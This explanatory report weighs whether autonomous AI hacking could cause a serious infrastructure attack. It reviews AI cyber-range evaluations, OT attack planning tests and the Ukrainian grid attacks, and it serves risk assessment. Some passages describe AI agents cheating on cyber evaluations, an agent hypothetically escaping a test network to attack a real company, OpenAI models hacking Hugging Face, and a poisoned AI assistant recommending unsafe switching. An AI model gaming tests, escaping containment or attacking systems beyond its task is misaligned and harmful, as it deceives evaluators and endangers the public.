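# Could AI systems that hack on their own cause a serious cyberattack on infrastructure, by intent, by accident or as a publicity exercise?

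## What a serious cyberattack on infrastructure is, and the argument that AI could cause one

On 13 November 2026, a communications failure grounded flights across the United States for about five hours. Before anyone knew the cause, officials had to address whether a cyberattack or a rogue AI system was responsible. They had no evidence of either but ruled nothing out, as Sunnucks reported in *‘We’re still looking at everything’*. A contractor later blamed two incompatible routers, according to The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop* (2026).

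A cyberattack is an attempt to get into or interfere with somebody else's computers without permission. Many attackers want data or money. Some target what the computers control, and when that is a power station, a waterworks, a railway or a telephone network, the victims include people outside the company that was attacked. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a survey from Australia's national science agency, defines critical infrastructure as the systems whose disruption would significantly affect public safety, economic stability, national security or essential services. Its examples include health care and finance as well as power, water, transport and communications, but hospitals and banks themselves depend on those last four.

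AI is relevant because a person no longer has to carry out every step of a break-in. A language model by itself only produces text. An AI agent is a language model that has tools, such as a command line or a browser, and runs in a loop until it stops or someone stops it. It can try a step, read the result and try another. Autonomous hacking means that an AI system carries out several linked steps of a break-in without a person choosing each one. Most of the concern is about frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time.

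### The stages of an intrusion

Breaking into a large organisation usually takes several steps. The intruder first needs a way in, perhaps a stolen password or a flaw in a machine that faces the internet. This usually gives them very little access, such as an account that can read only one employee's email. So they try to gain the privileges of an administrator, who can install software and change other people's accounts. They then move through the network from the machine they first reached to the one that matters, which may sit behind several further checks. Only then can the intruder act on the target by copying files, locking them for ransom or stopping something from working.

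Real intrusions go back and forth between these stages, since each new machine can mean starting again with few privileges. MITRE, a US non-profit organisation that maintains a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods, divides an attack on industrial control systems into twelve stages, among them keeping a foothold, evading detection and gathering information about the plant. Two of the twelve have no real counterpart in an attack on an office. As MITRE defines them, one consists in preventing a plant's safety and protection functions, and its human operators, from responding to a failure or a hazard. The other consists in manipulating, disabling or damaging the physical process itself. MITRE lists fourteen techniques for defeating protective responses, more than for any other stage, and only two for gaining privileges. (A count of techniques is not a count of attacks, but it gives some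 idea of where the extra work lies.)

An intrusion has stages, so an AI system can help with some of them and still be far from able to carry out a whole attack. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a technical report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, distinguish two ways AI could add to the danger. Under "uplift", a person runs the attack and AI makes the work faster or easier. Under "autonomy", the AI system is the main operator from the first reconnaissance to the final objective. They test for uplift with short puzzles that each exercise one technical skill, and for autonomy with whole simulated attacks. A model might do very well on the puzzles and still fail partway through a simulated attack.

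Uplift is the difference between what an attacker achieves with AI and what the same attacker would have achieved without it, so it is easy to overstate. A state's hacking team that would have broken in anyway has gained little, even if an AI system wrote all of its code. A novice who gets halfway through an attack with AI's help has gained a great deal, but may not have harmed anyone.

### Office computers and the computers that run machines

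Information technology (IT) stores and moves information such as email, billing data and customer records. Operational technology (OT) is the computers and controllers that monitor and run physical equipment. NIST, the US standards institute, says in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) that many of the differences between IT and OT arise because a program running in OT directly affects the physical world.

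In a town's water tower, a sensor measures the water level. A programmable logic controller (PLC), a small, rugged computer at the pumping station, reads the sensor, starts the pump when the level drops and stops it when the water has risen. This happens automatically, day and night. A water company has many such sites, so it uses a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system to gather their readings in one control room and send commands back. A few operators can then monitor and adjust hundreds of pieces of equipment without travelling to each site. Electricity companies use SCADA in the same way across far larger areas.

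An intruder who reaches these systems could cause several kinds of trouble, which NIST sorts by effect:

- Blocking the flow of information can leave operators unable to see the plant, or unable to control it.
- Unauthorised commands, or changes to the thresholds at which alarms sound, can damage equipment or shut it down.
- False readings can lead the operators to take the harmful action themselves.
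- Interference with protection systems endangers expensive equipment that is hard to replace, and interference with safety systems endangers people.

OT operators typically put safety first, then the integrity and availability of the system, and then the secrecy of its data. This makes some ordinary security practices harder to follow. An office can install an urgent software fix overnight and tolerate some disruption, but NIST advises plants to test a fix under field conditions first. Plant equipment also stays in service for a long time. However, a well-designed plant can fall back from full automation to manual operation, while very few offices have a similar fallback for email.

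Isolation once provided much of OT's protection. Early OT ran on specialised hardware, used its manufacturers' own protocols and had few connections outside the plant. Companies have since moved to standard computers and networks, partly for remote access and partly to feed data to the business side, and NIST warns that this leaves OT significantly less isolated than earlier systems. Thapa and colleagues add that the older approach to security also assumed that decisions happen at a human pace. They argue that frontier AI strains such assumptions, both when attackers use it and when operators install it themselves.

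### What makes an attack serious

Without a measure of seriousness, any intrusion at a water company could count as a serious attack. *Threat-based Security Controls to Protect Industrial Control Systems* (2025) lists what attacks on control systems can lead to: damaged equipment, operators unable to monitor the process, interrupted service and deaths. The most useful common measure is person-hours of lost service, the number of people affected multiplied by the hours they were without the service. Financial losses, physical damage and deaths are recorded alongside it.

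In a hypothetical attack, an intruder stops the pumps that supply a town of 60,000 people. Engineers work the pumps by hand and restore water to 40,000 people after four hours and to the other 20,000 after ten. The loss is 40,000 × 4 plus 20,000 × 10, or 360,000 person-hours. If the town had a storage tank that kept every tap running for the first four hours, the 40,000 would not lose water, the 20,000 would go without for six hours, and the loss would fall to 120,000 person-hours. The tank would cut the harm by two thirds even though the intrusion was identical, so nobody could work out the severity of this attack from the computers alone.

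The measure has obvious faults. It counts one person without water for a hundred hours the same as a hundred people without it for one hour, though the first is plainly worse. It also counts an hour without a telephone signal the same as an hour without power, even in extreme weather or for someone on a ventilator. And it misses damage that outlasts the interruption. Otis Alexander, an engineer at MITRE, distinguishes attackers who try to interrupt a critical service from those who try to physically damage equipment. The distinction matters for recovery because operators can restart an undamaged machine but have to replace a broken one, and may be running without a spare in the meantime. A figure in person-hours therefore needs a note on deaths, injuries, cost and damaged equipment.

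Data theft should be counted separately from disruption. A gang that copies the names and bank details of a million electricity customers has committed a large crime but caused zero person-hours of lost power. MITRE likewise lists the theft of operational information separately from lost productivity and damage to property when it categorizes what attackers achieve. Theft and disruption can be connected, since stolen drawings of a plant might help someone disrupt it later, and MITRE notes that a disruption can serve as cover for a theft.

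Any exact threshold for "serious" would be arbitrary, but an attack can reasonably be called serious if it kills or badly injures people, destroys equipment that takes months to replace, or interrupts a service for far more person-hours than its failures do in an ordinary year. By that standard, cutting off a large city for three days is serious and cutting off a village for an afternoon is not, regardless of how sophisticated the attack is.

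### Four origins of a disruption

When a control-room screen freezes, the operator cannot tell from the screen why it froze. NIST names hostile governments, terrorist groups and disgruntled employees as sources of threats to OT, and in the same sentence natural disasters and human error. For keeping the water running this breadth makes sense, because a pump that someone can work by hand is useful whatever stopped the automatic one. For judging how much danger AI adds, the causes have to come apart:

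- **A deliberate attack** is one that a person or group intends, whether for money, for military or political advantage, or out of malice. AI may do much of the work or none.
- **An unordered attack** is a break-in by an AI agent that no person instructed or intended. Someone gave the agent a task, but the break-in was no part of what they asked for.
- **A staged attack** is a real intrusion or disruption that someone deliberately arranges for the attention it will bring.
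- **An ordinary failure** involves no attack at all: a storm, a worn part, a bad software update, a contractor's mistake.

A staged attack is a type of deliberate attack, but it is listed separately because the person behind it wants the event to become known, and may want it to look worse than it is, while most intruders would rather stay hidden. An exaggerated incident is a real event that somebody presents as more dangerous or more impressive than the evidence supports. Any of the four types of event, including a failed router, can be exaggerated.

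One event can also have two origins. Suppose a criminal points an AI agent at a hospital and, while looking for a way in, the agent also breaks into a power company the criminal had never thought about. The attack on the hospital is deliberate, but nobody ordered the one on the power company.

A harder case is a test that people knowingly run without adequate isolation. Engineers build a simulated network to measure how well an AI agent can hack, and they know that the simulation still has a route to the internet. Closing the route would take a week and make them miss their deadline, so they go ahead without closing it. The agent finds the route and stops a real company's control server. The engineers ordered the agent to hack, but they did not order or want it to hack that company.

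Under the definitions above, this is an unordered attack even though the engineers knew the risk, because running a known risk is different from aiming at the harm. Criminal law calls it recklessness and distinguishes it from intention, and NIST classes failure to follow established procedures as unintentional. Calling the attack unordered describes only where it came from and doesn't excuse the engineers, who may deserve more blame than many people who intend minor harm.

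The attack in this story would count as staged if a manager had left the route open in the hope that an escape would make the company's model look formidable. It would be closer to a deliberate attack if the engineers had been practically certain that the agent would get out and attack somebody, because their claim that they didn't intend it would be less credible. The computer logs might be the same in all three versions. The versions differ in what people knew and wanted, and the evidence for that is in emails, budgets and testimony.

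### The argument for a credible threat

People who worry about AI and infrastructure tend to make several claims at once. Laid out separately, the argument runs:

1. An AI system can break into a defended network unaided.
2. This skill carries over to OT, far enough to stop or damage a physical service.
3. Either someone who has access to such a system also has a motive to use it in this way, or the system acts unbidden.
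4. The defences in place do not stop the attack before it does harm.
5. The resulting harm is large compared with the harm from ordinary failures.

Therefore AI systems pose a credible threat of a serious attack on infrastructure. A credible threat is one with a large enough chance of happening to be worth spending money and effort to reduce, though it need not be likely.

The argument needs all five premises, so refuting any one of them is enough to defeat it. The premises aren't independent. A system that can find its way through an unfamiliar control network has probably already got past several defences, so the chance that defences fail should be estimated assuming the earlier premises hold. Multiplying five separate estimates as if the premises were independent therefore tends to understate the threat. With an 80 per cent chance for each premise, that method gives the conclusion about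 a 33 per cent chance.

The worry about deliberate attacks doesn't depend on the claim that AI systems can break in unaided. A person who steers an AI system through the difficult steps could do just as much harm, and the question is then about uplift, meaning how much the system adds to what that person could do without it. An attack that nobody ordered does require autonomy, since by definition nobody is steering the system towards the break-in.

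The premise about motive and access is two premises joined by "or", and evidence about one has no bearing on the other. For example, evidence that hostile governments have good reasons to hold back doesn't show whether an agent might accidentally leave its test environment. A staged attack falls under the premise about motive, since the motive is publicity.

There is also some tension between the claim that defences fail and the claim that the harm is large. Defences need to fail only once, at an important target, for the harm to be serious. NIST describes the US electricity grid as thousands of public and private utilities and rural cooperatives, so an attacker has many possible targets. But if the badly defended utilities are mostly small, most successful attacks will be ones that few people notice. The argument therefore holds only if a large target is reachable or many small targets fail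 together.

Whether the harm counts as large depends on the base rate, meaning how often and how badly services fail with no attacker involved. The answer can differ depending on whether the comparison is between single events or totals over time. One attack might be worse than any ordinary failure in a decade and still add little to the person-hours of service lost to storms and worn-out equipment over the same ten years.

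## How well AI systems can break into computer networks without human help

The argument's first premise is that an AI system can break into a defended network without human help. AI systems can now take over simulated company networks from start to finish, including one that specialists had worked to secure, but none of the main published tests included people defending the network during the attack. Whether the premise holds therefore depends mostly on what counts as "defended". Much of the evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, often before their release.

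### Tests of single skills

In the simplest tests, a model is given one flaw in one program and must write an exploit, which is code or input that uses the flaw to make the program do something its owner never allowed. *CyberGym* (2025) uses 1,507 real flaws from 188 software projects. The agent receives a description of the flaw and the unrepaired code, and has to produce an input that triggers the flaw. Triggering a flaw may only crash the program, and an attacker usually wants control of it. *ExploitGym* (2026) tests the harder task of turning a flaw into that kind of attack, using 898 real flaws in ordinary programs, a web browser's engine and the core of the Linux operating system. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview exploited 157 of them (17 per cent) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 exploited 120 (13 per cent).

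Those percentages are hard to turn into an estimate of risk. An intruder needs an exploit only for something the target runs, not for most software. But somebody had already found all 898 flaws, and finding a flaw is a large part of the work.

Some other tests of this kind are now almost too easy to measure further progress. On Cybench, a common set of security puzzles, models' scores rose from 10 per cent in early 2024 to 82 per cent in November 2025, according to *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* by Irregular, a company that tests how well AI models can hack. On AISI's expert-level puzzles, GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4 per cent and Mythos Preview 68.6 per cent, a difference The Decoder describes as within the margin of error.

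Small chances of failure add up over a long attack. An agent that gets each step of a 32-step attack right 95 per cent of the time, and cannot retry a step, completes the attack in 19 per cent of attempts. Irregular saw a similar pattern in late 2025. Models often wrote correct commands and proposed sensible next steps, but over a long intrusion they lost track of the network, drifted from the plan and did not try another approach when one failed.

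### The 32-step range

A cyber range tests the whole sequence of an attack. AISI's range, The Last Ones, simulates a corporate network. Its designers planted a chain of weaknesses that takes 32 steps to exploit, from the first reconnaissance to control of the entire network. The agent starts with access to the network, which nobody defends. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

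AISI's original paper on the range, *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, gave a lower estimate of 14 hours for an expert to complete the attack. It compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a budget of 10 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), GPT-4o averaged 1.7 steps and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8. The best single run in the study completed 22 steps, about two thirds of the total, but these were mostly the easier ones and would take an expert only about 6 of the 14 hours.

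The models completed more steps when they could use more tokens per attempt, and each tenfold increase in tokens added a similar number of steps. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 per cent, and Opus 4.6 averaged about 16 steps on the larger budget. The study found no plateau, and when AISI later tested Mythos Preview, performance was still rising at 100 million tokens.

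Part of the reason is probably that an agent with a large budget can retry steps that fail. In the example above, one independent retry at each step would raise the chance of finishing all 32 from 19 to 92 per cent. Buying more tokens takes no skill, so an attacker with money and little knowledge could get the extra steps too. A claim that a model "can't finish the range" applies only to a particular budget.

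In April 2026 AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all 32 steps, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* later reported that a newer version of the same model finished in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent, so the difference between 3 and 6 could easily be luck.

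By July, AISI's simulated corporate network was too easy for the best models. *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026), an analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could both consistently take over the network.

### How fast the ability has grown

AISI measures the trend with a time horizon, which is the length of task that a model can complete at a given reliability, usually 80 per cent. Length is measured by how long a human expert would take, not how long the model takes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes, so AISI would expect it to succeed at four out of five tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, provided they resemble the tasks in the test.

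In November 2025 AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months. The horizon would grow nearly threefold in a year at the first rate and nearly sixfold at the second. The February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever single model is left out, and results on software tasks from METR, a research non-profit, imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then came in well above even the faster trend. AISI couldn't tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a steeper trend.

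The same set of tasks can't easily settle that. Its longest task would take an expert 12 hours, and only six would take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even under the 2.5-million-token cap that AISI imposes to keep results comparable over the years. Without the cap, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. The human times are also somewhat uncertain, since AISI timed experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reported that the British government was still citing both doubling times at the start of December 2026, along with the observation that the strongest later models were improving even faster.

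Epoch AI measures this differently, using a cyber version of its Capabilities Index that tracks how well models can develop exploits and use them to hack into realistic systems. Epoch's chart, published in July after OpenAI models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, places Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol far above the earlier trend. This agrees with AISI's finding of a jump in 2026. However, an index can show that one model is much better than another without showing which networks either could break into.

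### A hardened network

AISI built its hardest range, Zero Energy, without a planned route for the attacker, because real networks don't have one. It spent five months on the work, with help from the security company SpecterOps and a review by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The range simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The company's corporate, management and research systems are separate, administrators have to use a dedicated workstation, and software on the machines monitors for malicious activity. The agent has to gain administrative control of the research systems. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would do this, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

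AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that two OpenAI models solved the Zero Energy range the first time AISI used it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs it completed and GPT-6 Astra in all 11, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. With so few runs, GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate could be as low as about 74 per cent, but that is still far more reliable than Mythos Preview, which succeeded in 3 runs out of 10 on a much easier network eight months earlier.

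The attacks were cheap but slow. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The agents were given only the objective. They ran experiments to work out how the protected services behaved, combined what they learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen such behaviour in its earlier ranges, where an agent could succeed by finding the weaknesses that the designers had left for it.

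A router configuration error weakens the result, because it let the models reach protected internal services that they should have had to break through to. The models still had no login details, but they in effect started from "assumed compromise", as if somebody had already got in, according to AISI (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). So Zero Energy is good evidence about what these models can do inside a well-secured network, but weak evidence about whether they can enter one from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting positions separately in the next version.

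### What OpenAI's "Critical" rating means

OpenAI had already given GPT-6 Astra a "Critical" rating for cybersecurity in September 2026. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than "High". Under OpenAI's rules, a model can reach Critical in either of two ways:

- It can find zero-days and develop working exploits for them, at all levels of severity, in many hardened real-world critical systems, without human intervention.
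- Given only a broad goal, it can devise a new strategy for a cyberattack and carry it out from start to finish against hardened targets.

The rating describes what a model can do under the right conditions, and OpenAI uses it to decide which precautions to take. It doesn't estimate how likely an attack is, and a model could receive it without ever having accessed a power station's controls. Some of the evidence for Astra's rating came from an OpenAI test built around 20 serious vulnerabilities. Fortune (2026) reported that the model found two additional, previously unknown flaws and used them in its attack.

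Outside testers only partly agree. AISI's researchers concluded that the Zero Energy results supported a Critical rating for both Astra models, according to News' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026). But Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could consistently exploit serious flaws in a range of targets but could not successfully attack fully hardened ones. That casts some doubt on the Critical rating, because its definition depends on hardened targets.

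Some of the disagreement may be about what counts as a hardened network. Zero Energy ran without one of Windows' stronger protections because that protection worked badly in the simulation. Its software updates also dated from before September 2026. The AISI result therefore can't show whether a fully updated network with every protection running would have stopped Astra.

### What the tests leave out

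AISI acknowledges that its earlier ranges had no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alert. *AGENTCYBERRANGE*, a paper from Fudan University (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), describes an attempt to fill these gaps. It uses eight company-like networks containing 156 machines, 113 of which are decoys that are not on any route to the goal. Some of the networks run antivirus software, and some have an AI agent acting as a defender that reacts to suspicious activity. A separate set of tasks covers the earlier stage of an attack, with 110 vulnerabilities in 15 real web applications.

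| | The Last Ones | AGENTCYBERRANGE | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route to the goal | Planted | Planted, among decoys | None planted |
| Defensive software | None | In some networks | Yes |
| A defender who reacts | None | Simulated by AI, in some networks | None |
| Getting in from outside | Not tested | Tested separately | Largely bypassed by mistake |

These conditions made the work much harder. GPT-5.5, the best of the six models that Liu, Dai and colleagues tested, completed 31.7 per cent of the tasks inside the networks and 16.1 per cent of the web tasks. Detailed hints raised those figures to 46.3 and 33.0 per cent. The agents wasted much of their effort on machines with no weakness to exploit. In one case they broke into a company's internal wiki but failed to search it properly for the passwords to the next system.

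However, the Fudan tests limited each task to two hours, and GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest success on Zero Energy took more than five. The Fudan figures are best read as showing what an earlier model could do within two hours.

Their observations about stealth may hold true for longer. When antivirus software deleted an agent's malicious file, the agent could alter the file and quickly get back in, so simple blocking often failed. Yet the agents repeatedly set off honeypots, which are fake services that exist to catch intruders, and left warnings in the logs. Irregular's scores suggest that newer models have made little progress on evasion, the skill an intruder would most need against people who are watching. GPT-6 Astra scored 52 per cent on evasion, compared with 51 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, although it solved all of the simulated network attacks, up from 94 per cent, and all of the vulnerability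 research tasks, up from 85 per cent.

The biggest remaining omission from these tests is human defenders. A typical successful run on Zero Energy lasted 15 hours or more, which would give a security team a long time to notice something odd. Many organisations have no such team, or don't have one at night. But according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, cautioned that the results provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

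Failure also has almost no consequences for an agent in these tests. The researchers reset the range after a failed run and start again, so an agent that succeeds 30 per cent of the time has a 97 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. A real target that notices the first attempt can close the route, which makes later attempts much less likely to succeed. This protects a particular organisation better than it protects organisations in general, because an attacker who doesn't care which company it breaks into can try ten different ones, and a company that doesn't notice an attempt has no reason to warn the others.

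Real networks are also messier than Zero Energy, which is small and sits entirely on the company's own premises, with no cloud services, real users or forgotten old equipment. An unfamiliar cloud system might stop an agent that did well in the simulation, but an intruder can trick real users, and old equipment is often the easiest way in. Infosecurity Magazine reports that, according to the NCSC, the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones.

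AISI also switched off the models' safeguards. With safeguards on, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in OpenAI's own test of attempts to get round its restrictions on hacking help, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Safeguards affect who can use a model's hacking ability but do not remove it. A more basic problem is that some models cheat. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so evaluators have to check that a good score came from the intended attack rather than a shortcut around the test.

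AISI calls the Zero Energy findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). This is a reasonable description of the models' abilities, because better tools, a larger budget or a person steering the agent could all improve the results. Their success rate against real companies could still be lower than in the test, because defenders who respond would reduce it.

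So far, the only evidence about real networks is expert judgement. Help Net Security reported that Haigh thinks it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British enterprise networks on their own. He bases this on the security practices the NCSC commonly finds in such networks, many of which fall well short of what AISI built.

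## What it takes to get from a computer break-in to a stopped physical service

The argument's second premise is that AI systems' skill at breaking into computers carries over to operational technology well enough for them to stop or damage a physical service. The evidence partly supports this. In tests during 2026, AI systems planned attacks on simulated water and power systems, completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system and moved a real robotic arm. None of these tests showed an AI system causing a lasting outage, and two well-documented attacks on Ukraine's power grid suggest why causing one is much harder.

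### Between the office network and the pump

An intruder who has taken over every office computer at a water company can read the email, copy the billing records and lock the staff out of both. The pumps will probably keep running, because the controller at each pumping station works without the office computers. To stop the water, the intruder has to get past several more obstacles.

One obstacle is the separation between the office and plant networks. Large operators usually keep operational technology (OT), the systems that control physical equipment, behind a firewall that lets through only approved traffic. Many add a buffer zone where the office and the plant can exchange data without connecting directly. The separation is rarely complete, and an intruder can get past the firewall by stealing the password of someone who is already allowed through.

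An intruder who reaches the plant side still has to know what to do there. A controller stores its settings as numbers, and the intruder may not be able to tell whether a number controls the main pump or a light in the car park. Two waterworks can buy the same controller and program it in completely different ways. On an electricity grid, opening a circuit breaker, which is a large switch, cuts the current through one line. But the high-voltage grid usually has a second route to the same customers, so someone who opens a breaker without knowing the layout may not cut off anyone's power.

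Safety systems act automatically. A relief valve opens when the pressure gets too high, and a protective relay, which monitors an electrical line, opens a breaker when it detects a fault. These systems are much better at preventing explosions than outages. Customers still lose service when a plant shuts down safely, so an intruder who only wants a stoppage might try to trigger a shutdown.

An intruder might stop a pump with one successful command, but the people who run the plant usually find out quickly that a service has stopped, if only because customers complain. They can walk up to the equipment and often switch it to manual control. To cause a large loss in person-hours, the intruder has to keep the service down after that, perhaps by breaking something that is slow to replace, disabling equipment that nobody can work by hand, or attacking again.

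An attack can sometimes stop a service without reaching the systems that control it. In May 2021 criminals locked office computers at Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel used on the US East Coast, and the company shut the pipeline for several days as a precaution. No evidence emerged that the criminals had reached the pipeline's controls. An operator may shut down a service because it can't send bills or can't tell how far an intruder has got, even if the intruder couldn't have stopped the service directly.

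Thapa and colleagues describe another route, in which the attacker exploits the target's own use of AI and never needs access to the controls. In their hypothetical example, a grid company has an AI assistant that looks things up in manuals and past incident reports. An attacker tampers with one of its sources, the assistant recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action, and an operator under time pressure carries it out.

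### The Ukrainian grid attacks

On 23 December 2015, intruders cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian distribution companies. Robert Lee, Michael Assante and Tim Conway reconstructed the attack in *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), and the journalist Kim Zetter described it in *Inside the Cunning, Unprecedented Hack of Ukraine's Power Grid* (2016).

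The preparation took more than six months. The intruders got into the office networks in the spring with infected email attachments. Firewalls separated those networks from the control systems, and the intruders collected employees' passwords rather than breaking through the firewalls. Staff used some of those passwords to log in to the control systems remotely, with no second proof of identity required. The intruders also had to learn three different control systems, since each company used its own.

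On the day, the attackers used the operators' own software to open breakers at dozens of substations. They then tried to keep the power off by disabling the devices that carried commands from the control rooms to many of the substations, erasing computers and flooding a call centre with calls so that customers couldn't report the outage. The companies sent engineers to the substations to close the breakers by hand, and power returned after one to six hours, depending on the area. Zetter reported that the control centres were still not fully working more than two months later.

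An electricity customer is a metered connection, usually a home or a business, so the number of people affected has to be estimated. If each customer represents 2.5 people, roughly the size of a Ukrainian household, and the average outage lasted three hours, the loss was 225,000 customers × 2.5 people × 3 hours, or about 1.7 million person-hours. An average outage of one hour would make it 0.6 million, and six hours would make it 3.4 million. The middle estimate is equivalent to a city of a million people losing power for about 1 hour 40 minutes, which is a small effect for more than six months of work by a skilled team.

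On 17 December 2016, intruders attacked one large transmission substation north of Kyiv. Ukrainian investigators said the intruders had been inside the grid operator's network for about six months. This time malicious software sent commands directly to the breakers, so nobody had to work the operators' screens. The attack cut off about a fifth of the electricity Kyiv was using at that time of night, and engineers restored it by hand in about an hour and a quarter. If a fifth of the city's roughly 2.9 million people lost power, the loss was about 0.7 million person-hours, less than half the 2015 figure, even though the attackers had better tools.

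The attackers may have meant the blackout to be only the first step, as Joe Slowik, then an analyst at the industrial security company Dragos, argued in *CRASHOVERRIDE* (2019). Their software also contained a tool for disabling protective relays. Slowik thinks they expected engineers to restore the power by hand, without working screens or protection, and to damage the equipment by doing so. The tool failed because of a programming mistake.

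According to Slowik, the attackers were trying to make manual restoration, which had ended the 2015 outage, cause the damage. The models that solved AISI's Zero Energy network repaired their own tools as they went, so an AI system might well have caught a mistake like the attackers'. It is much less certain that the relays would then have failed as the attackers hoped, or that anything would have broken.

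### Planning an attack

The Ukrainian attackers needed a plan that fitted the equipment they were targeting. Frenos, a security company, tested whether AI models could produce such a plan. Sabin (2026) reported the study in October 2026 in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*, though "hacking" overstates what the study measured.

Frenos gave ten models information about a target, the access an intruder already had, the actions available and the goal. The models had to put the actions in an order that would reach the goal, and the researchers checked in a simulator whether each plan would work. Key4biz's *Come l'AI aiuta a pianificare attacchi cyber a reti elettriche e idriche* reports that six were frontier models and four were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

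The headline figure of 16,980 tests makes the study sound larger than it was. According to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*, 13,884 of those tests concerned individual decisions and 576 were simulated runs. Only 2,520 asked for a complete plan, and the success rates that made the news come from those:

| Models | Plans that worked |
|---|---|
| Best three frontier models | 92.9%, 91.9% and 89.5% |
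| Other three frontier models | 31.9%, 18.8% and 17.9% |
| Best foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Best US open-weight model | 5.2% |

Three of the six frontier models failed most of the time, and an open-weight model did better than all three. This matters because a developer can't withdraw an open-weight model once people have copies. Infobae's *Una investigación advierte que la IA puede planear ataques contra redes eléctricas* (2026) relays a warning that freely available models will make such attacks easier sooner or later. That may well be right, but the study measured ten models at one point in time, so it can't show when this would happen.

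The test's larger limitation is that the researchers told the models at the start what equipment the target had, who could reach it and what it would do. The attackers in the Ukrainian case spent months working out the equivalent. Even with this information, some of the models' plans skipped necessary steps or assumed access that the intruder didn't have. Key4biz notes that a competent person could catch such errors. The results are therefore more relevant to whether AI can help human attackers than to whether it can attack on its own.

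However, Infobae reports that even a failed attack might interrupt industrial systems, because they can be very sensitive to unexpected traffic and commands. An incompetent intruder could therefore stop part of a plant without knowing how, whereas in an office network they would usually do little harm.

Frenos also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells a platform that simulates attacks on OT and promotes it in CIO Influence's *Frenos Launches Industry’s First IT/OT Cybersecurity Intelligence Catalog*.

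### Attacking a simulated plant

AISI's industrial range, Cooling Tower, requires a model to carry out an attack instead of describing one. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. It is shorter than AISI's 32-step corporate range, but models initially made little progress on it. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers models released up to February 2026. The most recent models completed an average of 1.2 to 1.4 steps, and no run by any model got past the third step.

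Claude Mythos Preview failed it too when AISI first tested the model, shortly after its announcement in April. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model got stuck on the IT sections of the range, so the failure revealed little about its skill with industrial equipment.

In May 2026, AISI reported that a newer version of the same model had completed all seven steps in 3 of 10 attempts, the first time any model had finished the range. The best result had gone from three steps to a complete attack in about three months, so any claim that AI "can't do OT" needs to include the date it was made.

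Like the corporate range, Cooling Tower is undefended and gives the model network access from the start. Completing it shows that a model can carry an attack through to an industrial controller in a simulation, but the simulation has no customers who could lose service and no engineers who could restore it. OpenAI's newest models reliably solved AISI's much harder Zero Energy network, but that network simulates a research company rather than a plant, so it doesn't show whether a model could stop a physical service either.

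### Moving real equipment

Booz Allen Hamilton, a US consulting company and government contractor, ran the tests that came closest to conditions in a working plant and published the results on 6 October 2026. It had frontier models attack an isolated laboratory in Chantilly, Virginia, that resembled a factory. Help Net Security reported in *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) that the models met all eight of the company's objectives.

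The laboratory had hundreds of devices, including real controllers, a SCADA system, a motor drive and a robotic arm. Its network had corporate, intermediate and production zones. The Greek outlet Infocom, citing The Register, reports that Booz Allen used two models and declined to name them. The staff gave the models the boundaries of the networks and some general directions, but no engineering documents or advanced guidance on OT.

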